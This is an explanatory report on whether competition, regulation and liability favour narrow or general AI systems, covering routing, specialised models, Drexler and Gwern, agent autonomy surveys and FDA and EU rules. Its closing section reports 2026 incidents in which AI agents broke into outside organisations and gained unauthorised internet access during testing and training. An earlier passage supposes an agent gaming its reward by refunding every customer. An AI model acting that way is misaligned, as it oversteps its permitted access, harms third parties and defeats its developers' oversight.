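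Tunguz, a technology investor, says the best available model is most clearly worth its price for designing software systems and their security. A company could apply this by sending those two kinds of work to Astra and starting everything else with a cheaper model.

Meta's advertising software picks a simpler or more complex model for each request, which shows that routing can work at a very large scale. For language models, *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) cites MasRouter, a research system that improved performance by 1.8 to 8.2 per cent while using less computation. Routing can improve performance because the most expensive model isn't always the best one for a particular request.

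Few businesses seem to buy routing as a separate service. Fortune (2026) reports that the share of Ramp's AI-buying customers paying for platforms that offer many companies' models rose from 4.5 per cent in January to 6.1 per cent in July. Ramp's next update put the figure at 6.4 per cent. These figures measure routing only roughly, because a business can use such a platform to buy one open model and send it everything, while another may write its own routing software and not be counted.

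AI developers may end up doing more of the routing themselves. Sarah Friar of OpenAI has said she would like business customers to pay for completed work instead of tokens. OpenAI would then have the same incentive its customers have now to route work to cheaper models, because it would keep the savings.

A router usually narrows what each model is used for, since each receives only some of the requests. It has less effect on what the models can do, because nearly all the available models are general.

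### Rogo and investment banking

Some companies buy a general model inside software designed for one industry. Rogo, a start-up valued at $2 billion, sells such software to investment banks and other financial firms. The software runs on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and Semafor reports that it automates much of the work of junior bankers at firms including Lazard, Jefferies and Tiger Global. Rogo also has dozens of bankers who work with its customers.

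OpenAI and Anthropic now compete directly with Rogo. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced agents that review balance sheets and draft pitch decks, the presentations bankers use to win business. But a banker at one of Rogo's customers told Semafor that the firm would keep Rogo even if OpenAI released something better, because employees already used Rogo throughout their work.

This is one banker's opinion, but it makes sense, because changing products would mean retraining staff, reconnecting the software to the firm's documents and checking that the new product handled everything the old one did. Rogo's chief executive, Gabe Stengel, argues that much of the product lies outside the model and that the big AI developers don't understand investment banking. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but OpenAI's decision to hire more than 100 former bankers suggests that it also thought it had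 more to learn about the field.

Businesses are much less loyal to the underlying models. Kharazian, in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, describes the cost of switching between OpenAI's and Anthropic's programming tools as minimal. Ramp (2026) found businesses reluctant to commit to either company. Contracts do little to change this. According to what businesses have told Ramp, customers have more bargaining power than the developers, who offer discounts to get large commitments.

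Rogo therefore benefits from competition among its suppliers. If one model becomes cheaper or better, Rogo can adopt it without bankers having to learn anything new. Customers stay for the narrow part of the product, its fit with one trade, and Rogo can easily replace the general part.

### Models trained for one job

A company can also buy or train a model that does only one kind of work. In September 2026 a start-up called TypeSafe AI released Jev, which makes decisions for other software and cannot hold a conversation. TypeSafe AI's founder, Diogo Almeida, previously worked at OpenAI on the research behind ChatGPT.

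A programmer can ask Jev for three types of decision: a choice from a list, a score, or the probability that the answer to a question is yes (Kumari, 2026, *What is Jev?*). A shop might give it a customer's email and four options, such as "refund" and "late delivery". Jev would return a probability for each option, and the shop's software could then send the email to the right department, or to a person if no option had a probability above, say, 90 per cent.

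A general language model can do the same job, but it writes its answer one token at a time, and the software then has to interpret the text. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) claims that Jev matches existing language models on this kind of decision while being about a hundred times faster and more efficient. If Jev were also a hundred times cheaper, a shop that paid $1,000 to sort a million emails with a general model, or a tenth of a cent each, would pay about $10 with Jev. A saving of that size would matter mainly to businesses that make far more than a million decisions.

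Almeida also writes that Jev can't hallucinate, or make things up. This is true only in the sense that Jev can't write sentences, so it can't invent a court case. It can still choose "refund" when the customer wanted a replacement, and give that mistake a probability of 99 per cent. TypeSafe says it trained Jev to give *calibrated* probabilities, meaning that about 90 per cent of the decisions it gives a 90 per cent probability turn out to be right. A buyer can test this by comparing a few thousand of Jev's decisions with the correct ones.

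The claims about speed and accuracy come from the company selling the product. Ramp's *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* provides outside evidence of demand. It reports that Jev gained a percentage point of market adoption within a month, which is fast for a new company. But early customers may only be trying the product, and their payments don't show that it is as accurate as a general model.

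Jev is also less narrow than it first appears. Like the spam filter at the start of this account, it produces probabilities instead of text, but it can handle a fairly broad range of subjects because a programmer can define a new decision without training a new model. The same model can sort emails and check expense claims.

The version of Gemini that Google adapted to recommend YouTube videos is a clearer example of a model trained for one job. The small gains reported over the older system come from Google's own tests, but Google published its method in much more detail than most companies do.

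Developers of general models also sell specialised versions of them. In September 2026 Google launched Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, for computer security, alongside the ordinary Gemini 3.8 Flash. A developer that owns the general model has an advantage in this market, because it can update the specialised version whenever it improves the general one.

Another start-up, NeoCognition, wants agents to specialise after a customer has bought them. According to The Next Web's *NeoCognition raises $40M seed to build AI agents that specialise through experience*, its agents would learn the rules of a particular workplace by working there, as a new employee does. The company argues that today's general agents are too unreliable to work independently because they lack this ability. It has raised $40 million to sell a solution, so this claim needs independent support. If the method worked, a customer would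 get a specialised agent without paying for a separate training project.

### The case for "task-relevant sufficiency"

Belova and colleagues, at Princeton University, make a broader argument for specialised models. They think most users need a model that reaches an expert's standard in one field at low cost, and gain little from one that knows everything. They call this "task-relevant sufficiency", and propose choosing the model *M* that maximises

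$$\frac{P_{\text{domain}}(M)}{E(M) + \lambda C(M)}$$

where $P_{\text{domain}}$ is the model's performance in the field, *E* is the energy it uses over its lifetime, including training, and *C* is its cost in money. The number λ sets how heavily money counts relative to energy.

They propose building many small language models, each an expert in one subject, and another small model that divides up questions and passes the parts to the right experts. To train each expert, developers would first build a *knowledge graph*, a network of facts such as which drugs affect which proteins. They would then generate practice questions by following chains of linked facts. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way on chains of one to three links reportedly beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the test's hardest medical questions, which used longer chains.

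This is useful evidence that a small model can be good enough for a well-defined job. However, the test questions had the same basic structure as the training questions, which favours a specialised model. A doctor's question may be hard for other reasons, such as a vague description of symptoms or a missing test result.

The formula doesn't require a minimum level of performance. Tossing a coin answers yes-or-no questions correctly half the time at almost no cost, so its ratio of performance to cost is very high, and a medical model that is right 95 per cent of the time would score lower. Belova and colleagues clearly don't intend this, since they write of reaching or exceeding an expert's standard. A formula closer to their argument would exclude every model below that standard, then choose the cheapest of the rest.

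The formula also leaves out the cost of mistakes. In the earlier example, Muse Spark was the better choice only when redoing a job cost less than $9. A hospital would need to add the expected cost of wrong answers to *C*, and for some medical decisions that cost would far exceed the price of any model.

Including the energy used in training creates another problem. Suppose a general model used 50 gigawatt-hours in training and people use it for a thousand different jobs. Assigning all 50 to one job gives a training energy figure a thousand times higher than assigning that job an equal share. A specialised model has fewer jobs to spread its training energy across, so the comparison depends heavily on how the energy is divided. A customer renting a model that already exists might reasonably ignore most of the training energy.

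Much of the evidence on cost concerns model size, price or computing equipment more than specialisation. Belova and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6, at $25 per million output tokens, is 11.4 times the price of DeepSeek-R1, at about $2.19. Both are general models, so the difference is a reason to compare prices rather than to specialise.

Their energy figures have a similar limitation. They cite an estimate of 29 watt-hours for a long question to DeepSeek-R1 on its developer's own servers, and calculate less than 0.001 watt-hours for a short question to an 8-billion-parameter model on a laptop. They acknowledge that the two tasks are too different to compare. The source of the 29 watt-hour estimate also gives a figure of about 7 watt-hours for the long question when DeepSeek-R1 ran on Microsoft's servers, so changing the equipment alone reduced the energy by about three-quarters. A small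 general model would also use little energy on a laptop.

Specialisation helps only if it lets a small model do work that would otherwise need a large one. This seems likely for some jobs, and the medical results support it. But somebody has to build and check a knowledge graph for every subject. Belova and colleagues describe software that extracts most of the facts from documents, starting from a small graph that people provide. This would be much cheaper than interviewing specialists, which the makers of expert systems did in the 1980s. Even so, each new field would need its own documents and checks, while a general model can attempt a new job as soon as someone describes it.

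### How much AI is still conventional?

These figures are least useful for measuring conventional machine learning, such as sales forecasts and fraud detectors, because Ramp counts card and invoice payments to suppliers. If a bank's staff train a fraud detector on the bank's own records and run it on its own computers, the bank pays no AI company. Meta's advertising models, which are among the most valuable narrow systems, would not appear in the figures either.

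The investment firm a16z found that 78 per cent of the chief information officers it surveyed at large companies were using OpenAI's models in production, and 44 per cent were using Anthropic's. This shows that general models are common in large companies, but not how many older systems still run beside them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the share of organisations using AI at 88 per cent, but that headline figure counts a company with one chatbot the same as a company with a hundred forecasting models.

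A better survey would have to decide what to count, such as predictions or running costs. Suppose a bank's fraud detector scores 10 million payments a day at a thousandth of a cent each, and the bank's staff send 10,000 requests a day to a general model at 17 cents each. The fraud detector makes 99.9 per cent of the bank's AI predictions but accounts for only about 6 per cent of the daily running cost, $100 out of $1,800.

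## Will competition push narrow tools towards general agents?

Two well-known arguments about competition in AI reach opposite conclusions, and both predate the commercial success of general-purpose models. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expected customers to want many task-focused services and to gain little from a single general agent. Gwern, a pseudonymous independent researcher, expected that systems that act would drive out those that only advise.

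### Drexler's case for services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes *comprehensive AI services*, in which AI systems can eventually do any task between them, but no single system can do them all. One service might translate, another might design aircraft parts, and others would build new services on demand.

He contrasted this with an "AGI agent", a single system that improves itself and pursues goals of its own in the world. His argument that such agents "offer no compelling value" has five steps:

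1. Customers value AI for the services it provides, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and care about how good, reliable and cheap those services are.
2. No single service needs every ability. A system that drives cars doesn't have to prove theorems.
3. Customers will keep wanting new services, so somebody needs a general ability to develop them.
4. Developing a service is itself a series of tasks, including working out what the customer wants, designing a system, testing it and improving it in use. AI can gradually take over these tasks as well.
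5. Automated development can therefore supply everything an AGI agent could supply. Building the agent too would be harder and riskier, with no practical benefit to justify it.

An AGI agent would need all the same functions, hidden inside one system. With separate services, developers can test each part, reuse the ones that work and have rival systems check each other's proposals. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, a blog post about Drexler's report, compares this with physical machines. The human body can run, lift and fight, but engineers built the car, the crane and the gun separately because nothing forced them to combine all three abilities in one machine.

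Drexler thought that somebody would probably build AGI agents "unless actively prevented", because so many people want to, and that comprehensive services would make it easier. He hoped that by then people would have powerful services to help them control the result. He claimed only that military and commercial competition don't require such agents. DeepMind and OpenAI are consistent with that claim, because their founders wanted AGI before they had customers for it.

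He also accepted that competition would lead people to give AI direct control of some decisions, such as those in financial trading or missile guidance, where a person is too slow. He expected people to keep control of strategic decisions, where they have more time and the right answer is less clear. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader can choose between them quickly if necessary. The chosen plan can include fast responses. American nuclear strategy, for example, took decades to develop but allows for an immediate counterattack.

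### Gwern's case for agents

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes an economic argument and an argument about learning. The economic one relies on *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computing about how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If a person's checks take up a share *h* of the total time, and the rest becomes *k* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

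$$\frac{1}{h + \frac{1-h}{k}}$$

If a person's checks take half of a process's time, making the rest instantaneous only doubles its speed. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell in a tiny fraction of a second. A firm whose program had to wait for a person would lose to one whose program did not.

The person also becomes a bigger obstacle as the AI improves. Suppose an AI system takes nine hours to prepare a report and a person takes one hour to check it.

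| AI's time | Checking time | Total | Time saved by dropping the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 hours | 1 hour | 10 hours | 10% |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 2 hours | 50% |
| 6 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour 6 minutes | 91% |

Amdahl's law applies to the time taken by one job, so it matters less to a company that mainly wants to complete more jobs. The company could run ten copies of the system and pay ten people to check the reports. Each report would still be ready in two hours or less once the system was fast enough. Running more copies doesn't help a trader, because a correct decision may be worthless a second later.

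Human checking can also stop being useful when there is plenty of time. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human players mostly chose among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. The players' role has since shrunk largely to preparing openings.

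Chess is unusually well suited to programs working without people, because a program can practise endlessly, everyone agrees who won, and a bad move harms nobody. A doctor who overrules a medical program may also make mistakes, but it is much harder to find out whether the doctor or the program was right.

Gwern argues, second, that systems learn better if they can act. Suppose a material cracks at an unknown temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees. A system that can choose its own tests would try 500 degrees first, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, and would find the limit to within a degree in about ten tests. A system given results at random temperatures might need a thousand or more. Similarly, AlphaGo improved from professional to superhuman standard by playing against itself, which let it explore positions absent from its records of human games.

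This is good evidence for letting a system act during training, but weaker evidence for letting the finished product act. AlphaGo learned by playing, but a developer could limit it to suggesting moves. Drexler's separation between developing a system and using it allows for this.

The history of language models partly supports both writers. GPT-3 learned its wide range of abilities from a fixed collection of text, without taking actions, which counts against the idea that a capable system must learn by acting. But developers have since made those abilities more reliable with reinforcement learning, which requires a model to act.

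Slate Star Codex asks a related question, whether anyone can fully separate thinking from acting. People improve their thinking by choosing what to look at, which books to read and whose advice to seek. A research assistant that can choose its own searches will often give better advice than one limited to the material it is given. Running a search is an action, though a far less risky one than moving money.

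### Can an agent always do at least as well?

Gwern also offers what the essay calls a "trivial proof" that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can choose to only give advice. It will therefore match the tool when action doesn't help, and do better when it does.

This is mathematically correct, since adding options cannot make the best option worse. But a company has to use the agent its developers managed to train, rather than the best possible one, and the trained agent has to know when to act. Gwern states two of the conditions for this. The agent needs enough data to learn to stop acting where action doesn't help, and where action does help, it must look far enough ahead for the benefits to outweigh the losses from trying things out.

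Suppose a correct decision is worth $10, a wrong one costs $100, and a person can catch every mistake at a cost of $2 per decision. If the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, it earns an average of $7.50 per decision as an adviser and $4.50 as an agent acting alone. The agent becomes the better choice when its error rate falls below 2 per cent, because its mistakes then cost less on average than checking.

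An agent that knew which decisions it was likely to get wrong could do better than either, by passing those decisions to a person and making the rest alone. Gwern's proof describes this kind of agent, but building one requires good estimates of its own reliability, which is a separate technical problem.

The proof also assumes that the agent's objective matches what its owner wants. When it doesn't, more freedom to act can make the result worse. If a company rewards a customer service agent for closing complaints quickly, the agent might learn to refund everybody. An adviser trained on the same objective might recommend the same refunds, but a manager could notice before the company paid them.

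### Two separate questions

Whether AI will be narrow or general is a separate question from whether it will advise or act, although Drexler and Gwern seem to be answering the same question. A trading program or a driverless taxi can work unsupervised and still do only one job.

Amdahl's law explains why the trading firm would remove the person who slows its program down, but not why it would give the program skills unrelated to trading. The main commercial reason to build broad systems is to share the cost of one large model across many uses, and that applies just as well to a general assistant that only gives advice.

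Drexler counted agents with a limited task among his "services", and he argued that a system with a narrow job could benefit from wide knowledge of the world. A good translator, for instance, needs to know something about whatever the text discusses. He objected to building one system that combines every ability with self-improvement and open-ended goals.

A program may still need breadth to do a long job autonomously. One that only fills in expense forms can pass anything unusual to a clerk. Without the clerk, it has to handle a receipt in Portuguese, a cancelled flight and an angry email from a hotel, each of which may be too rare to justify a separate system. Slate Star Codex similarly doubts that narrow training is enough for tasks with few past examples, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack. Competition to automate whole jobs could therefore favour general systems, even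 if competition to speed up a single step does not.

### What general-purpose models changed

Many readers thought Drexler was describing an economy where companies train a new model from scratch for each task, starting with those cheapest to automate. Training separate models made sense when training was cheap, but much less once good performance required an enormous training run that many tasks could share.

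Drexler's report came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. He had little reason to consider a single model that could translate, summarise, write programs and answer medical questions. Such models undermine his second step. No service needs every ability, but a company may still provide them all in one model because keeping them separate would cost more.

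Competition leaves more room for specialisation in how people use and run AI than in how companies train it. A company with a busy translation service still has a reason to use a smaller model built for translation, while a model that helps run a company may need to stay broad. The economy could then contain many specialised products, most of them based on a few general models. Only a few firms could afford to train those models, and a fault in one could spread to every product based on it.

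Drexler revised his view along similar lines in 2023. He wrote that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but that language models had shown how one general technology could provide many of them. He accepted that this considerably weakened his argument that a single broad system would be too complex, though he did not think it settled the matter. He also thought general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed.

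He kept his main conclusion and still knew of no convincing argument that a single powerful agent was more valuable than a collection of task-focused ones. In his view, the ease of adapting language models supported the idea of services, because the same general ability could fill many limited roles. This defence is reasonable, but it gives up much of what made the original prediction distinctive. If "services" can include one model doing a thousand different jobs, the theory no longer predicts that AI systems will be narrow in what they can do.

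### Tool World and Agent World

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, tried to estimate how much economic growth is at stake. He compared a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where AI can replace them. His model calculates the economy's output as

$$Y = K^{\alpha}\left[A(H + \omega N)\right]^{1-\alpha}$$

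where *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, *A* is the level of technology, *H* is the number of human workers, *N* is the number of AI agents, and ω is how many human workers each agent can replace. Capital's share, α, is 0.35. In Tool World *N* is zero, so AI can raise output only by helping human researchers improve technology. In Agent World, firms can create more workers by buying more computers. If there were as many agents as people and each did one person's work, output would immediately be about 57 per cent higher with the same capital and technology.

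Agents also do research in Agent World, and from some point between 2026 and 2030 they can multiply faster than the supply of computers grows. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, with different values for the uncertain numbers.

| Scenario | Average annual growth | Median annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| No further effect from AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% |
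| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% |

By 2045, Agent World's economy is on average 3.55 times as large as Tool World's, but a minority of runs with explosive growth pulls up this average. If both economies grew at their median rates for 20 years, Agent World's would still be about 1.65 times as large. In about 2 per cent of runs, Tool World grows slightly faster because the agents are inefficient and short of computing power.

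Sytsma points out that the general result is unsurprising, since the model assumes that the human population limits growth in Tool World but not in Agent World. The model also assumes that agents are safe, that they are perfect substitutes for people, and that displaced workers move smoothly into other activities. Of the uncertain inputs, the number of agents that a given amount of computing power can support affects the results most. Sytsma describes the evidence for this number as highly speculative and tries values that differ by a factor of a thousand. The results are better read as consequences of these assumptions than as a forecast.

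The comparison also changes breadth and autonomy together. Sytsma describes Tool World's AI as both specialised and assistive, so a general assistant that only gives advice and a driverless taxi both fall outside the two worlds. The extra growth comes from adding workers that need no human supervision. The model cannot separate the growth that would require general agents from the growth that many narrow autonomous systems could provide.

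A large gain to the economy is not necessarily a large gain to the company that moves first. In the model, economies where agents make up less than a quarter of the research workforce grow only slightly faster than Tool World. The dramatic gains come when agents make up more than 90 per cent. A government might see this as a reason to hurry, but a firm deciding whether to remove one approval step will look at its own costs and risks.

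Sytsma also calculates that safety or other benefits worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the economy's 2025 output would make up for Tool World's slower growth through 2045, depending on how strongly people dislike risk.

### How much businesses let agents do

The best evidence on how businesses build agents comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025). Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. They based their main results on the 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot.

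In 68 per cent of these systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes. For 74 per cent, developers rely mainly on people to judge how well the agent works. More than 90 per cent serve human users rather than other software. In the interviews, teams said they try agents on their own employees first, because mistakes there do less damage and someone is there to notice them. Pan and colleagues conclude that organisations deliberately give up some capability to keep control.

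Speed was rarely the main concern, unlike in Gwern's trading example. Two-thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and only 5 of the 20 teams interviewed needed responses in real time. Teams whose agents took minutes reported that their agents were still about ten times faster than people, so there was little pressure to remove the check to save a few minutes.

Several of the questions had fewer than 70 respondents each, and many respondents came through the researchers' own professional networks and events, so the figures cannot show exactly how common each practice is. But the interviews explain why a company would want short, supervised tasks, and reliability was the developers' biggest difficulty. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) tested leading models on realistic workplace tasks and also concluded that they were not yet reliable enough to work alone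 for long periods.

The largest cost of using an unreliable agent can be the time people spend checking its work. Suppose checking each attempt takes a fifth of the time a person would need to do the job. If the agent succeeds half the time and starts again after each failure, the person will check two attempts on average, which takes 40 per cent of the time needed to do the job. If it succeeds once in ten attempts, checking will take twice as long as doing the job. Making the model more reliable or having software do the checking would reduce this time, but making the model cheaper to run would not.

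Programming already has such software, and people have given agents the most freedom there. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it work without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among people who had used it for 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent.

These experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something went wrong. Some of the difference may exist because people who trusted the agent from the start were more likely to keep using it.

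The longest uninterrupted stretches of work, or turns, grew quickly. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. But the median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of them, and only 0.8 per cent seemed impossible to undo. The company used Claude to classify the actions, and could not see all the checks its customers made afterwards. People were involved in 67 per cent of actions in the most complex tasks, compared with 87 per cent in the simplest, probably in part because few people want to approve hundreds of small steps.

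Developers have since designed agents to ask for approval less often. InfoQ's *Inside Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026) describes a setting in which a programmer gives Claude Code a goal and the agent writes, runs and corrects the code, asking for approval only before sensitive operations. This is close to what we would expect from the superset argument if an agent can recognise risky actions, although the programmer remains responsible for those actions.

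### Which predictions have held up?

Drexler was right that customers mostly want particular services. Even companies that build agents usually give them a limited job. He was also right that creating new services would become much easier, though not in the way he expected. Seventy per cent of the deployed systems in Pan and colleagues' survey use existing models without further training, so developers create a new service mostly by writing instructions and connecting the model to other software. They often combine models too, and a few of the teams interviewed paired a specialised chemistry model with a general one.

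His argument that customers would have no use for a single broad system has held up much less well. It still applies to the self-improving agent with open-ended goals that he described, which no company sells. But most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed chose the most capable general models they could get, and said the cost was negligible compared with the wages of the experts whose time the models saved.

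Gwern was right that users would want AI to do the work, not just describe how to do it. Programmers have given it more freedom as they gained experience. The prediction that agents would displace tools "unless they're considerably worse" is harder to test, because in many jobs unsupervised agents have been considerably worse. The distinction between agents and tools is also becoming less useful for describing the market, since the same model can advise one customer and act for another.

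The leading general agents began as language models that were already broad when they could do little more than produce text. Developers then gave them tools and trained them to act. Neither argument describes this path. Fraud detectors and advertising systems could already act without human approval, but competition did not turn them into general agents. Those systems improved at their own tasks and, in Meta's case, expanded into closely related ones.

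## Do law, liability and safety concerns favour narrow systems?

Rules and accidents can change which kind of AI is more profitable by making one kind more expensive to test, sell or run. Medical regulators have mostly approved products with one stated purpose, which favours narrow systems. European law is less one-sided because it places duties on both developers of general-purpose models and makers of some very simple narrow products.

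### Approval for a stated purpose

In the United States, a company that wants to sell software for diagnosing or treating disease usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA judges a product by its *intended use*, the medical purpose for which the company offers it. Most AI devices have reached the market through a procedure called 510(k), for products of moderate risk. A company with software that looks for bleeding in brain scans would go through roughly these steps:

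1. It writes down the intended use, such as flagging suspected bleeding in adults' scans so that a radiologist reads those scans first.
2. It finds a similar product that is already legally on sale.
3. It tests the software on scans that specialists have checked, and reports how often the software misses bleeding or raises a false alarm.
4. The FDA decides whether the new product is "substantially equivalent" to the older one in its intended use, technology and performance.

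The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices since 1995, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology.

A narrow system suits this approval procedure because a company can test everything the system does. If the software finds 190 of 200 bleeds, its measured success rate is 95 per cent, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Software that reported on a hundred conditions would need 200 confirmed cases of each for similar precision. If one of those conditions appears in one scan in a thousand, the company would have to search about 200,000 scans to find 200 cases. The company might also find no older product with the same intended use, in which case it would need a different route to approval.

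Updates are another difficulty, because the FDA assesses a device at one point in time and expects it to stay much the same afterwards. Since 2022, American law has let companies submit a plan of future changes so that they don't need a new application for each one. This works better for companies that control their own software than for those that build on a rented language model, which its developer may change for reasons unrelated to medicine.

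By June 2026 the FDA had apparently authorised no device based on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. This may be partly because the technology is new. In March the agency gave "breakthrough" status to RecovryAI's app for patients, but that status does not allow the company to sell it.

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments on how to regulate these products. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the agency acknowledged that "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for its usual testing. It suggested assessing these products more the way medical schools and licensing boards assess doctors. A company would first test the product's knowledge and safety on standard questions, then check it in realistic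 conditions, for example by running it alongside doctors without letting it affect their patients.

Even under this approach, the FDA would evaluate the finished product for its intended use and leave evaluation of the underlying general model to the manufacturer. A developer could voluntarily give the agency a confidential file about its model, and any company building on that model could refer to the file with the developer's permission. This would help general-purpose models, because one file could serve dozens of medical products, each with a narrow purpose.

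The comment period ended on 19 October 2026. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could take several months or years.

Approval by intended use also has a loophole for general products. A company that sells a chat assistant without making medical claims for it usually won't need FDA clearance, even though many customers will ask it about their symptoms. A start-up that sold the same model as a symptom checker would probably need it. Covington points out that the FDA's paper does not settle which functions count as medical devices.

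The FDA seems more concerned about autonomy than breadth. Lenz (2026) describes the FDA's proposed scale in *Regulating a Moving Target*. It runs from software that only informs, through software that directs a doctor's actions, to software that acts alone. The expected risk rises with autonomy and with the harm a wrong answer could do. Congress has already exempted some software that advises doctors, provided they can check the basis of its recommendations themselves. Carey reports in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that guidance from January 2026 may make it easier to use language models this way. A broad model that explains its advice may therefore face fewer rules than a narrow one that adjusts a patient's insulin pump.

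### The two parts of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates some companies because their models are broad, and others because of what people use their systems for.

| | General-purpose models | High-risk uses |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a company under the rules | Its model can do a wide range of distinct tasks | Its system serves a listed purpose, such as choosing job applicants or judging credit, or is a safety part in certain products |
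| Main duties | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy, summarise the training data | Manage risks, check data quality, keep records, allow human oversight, show that the system is accurate |
| Timing | Duties since August 2025; the European Commission can enforce them since August 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

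Developers of the largest general-purpose models must also test for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. GPT-4 would be over this threshold and GPT-3 well under it, by the estimates given earlier.

High-risk duties depend on what a system is used for, not on its size or breadth. A program that ranks job applicants with a simple statistical formula can fall under them, while a chat assistant that writes recipes does not. The fraud detector in earlier examples is also exempt, because the Act excludes financial fraud detection from its rules on credit scoring. A company that adapts a chat assistant to rank applicants takes on the high-risk duties for that product, regardless of what the assistant's developer has already done.

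It is therefore unclear which kind of system the Act favours. Suppose meeting the high-risk duties costs $300,000 per product, whether the company builds a narrow system or adapts a general one. That doesn't change which option is cheaper, but the company may decide not to automate the task because of the added cost.

The duties on general-purpose models raise the cost of building those models but not narrow ones, though the developer can spread that cost over many customers. In the earlier illustration, a developer needed about 529 tasks to recover the cost of a $1 billion model. If the rules added $50 million, it would need about 555. Small developers would find such a cost much harder to bear than OpenAI or Google.

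The high-risk duties could cost a company more if it adapts a general model, because it has to explain the accuracy of a model it didn't build. This would favour narrow systems in hiring, credit and similar fields. But in an amendment that took effect in July 2026, legislators postponed these duties for makers of high-risk products, whichever kind of model they use, and left the duties on general models in force.

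California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, has no comparable rules for narrow products. Its main duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a general-purpose model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. These developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the penalty alone is unlikely to persuade it to build narrower systems.

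### Liability

Liability gives companies a more general reason to limit what a system can do. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount, rejecting the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told him. A company therefore has good reason to stop its customer service assistant from giving tax advice, since it could have to pay for mistakes in work it never wanted the assistant to do.

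The EU has extended this pressure to software makers. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for injury and some other losses from a defective program without proving negligence. Courts have to consider how the maker could reasonably expect people to use the product. A general assistant has far more foreseeable uses than a program that reads brain scans, so its developer could face more claims.

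This favours limiting what a system is used for more clearly than it favours building systems with narrow abilities. The airline can reduce its risk by restricting a general model to questions about flights, which is much cheaper than building a narrow one. Large developers can also pay occasional claims more easily than small specialist firms. Few courts have decided cases about general-purpose models, so it is hard to know how much liability will add to the cost of these models.

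### Agents that broke out of tests

In 2026 the developers of general models began to face safety problems that narrow systems rarely create. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Nine days later Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google and Meta reported similar incidents. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* describes the consequences so far as insignificant, but OpenAI has had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

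OpenAI and then Anthropic halted some reinforcement learning in response, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again after one of them gained unauthorised access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* dates the restart to 1 October. By then OpenAI had barred internet access during this training and cancelled the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

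Anthropic took a more expensive step on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it would delay the main training run for its next model from November until at least January, to improve the model's security and alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to this work. And it will wait 14 days after training a leading model before using it for research on making later models more capable, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

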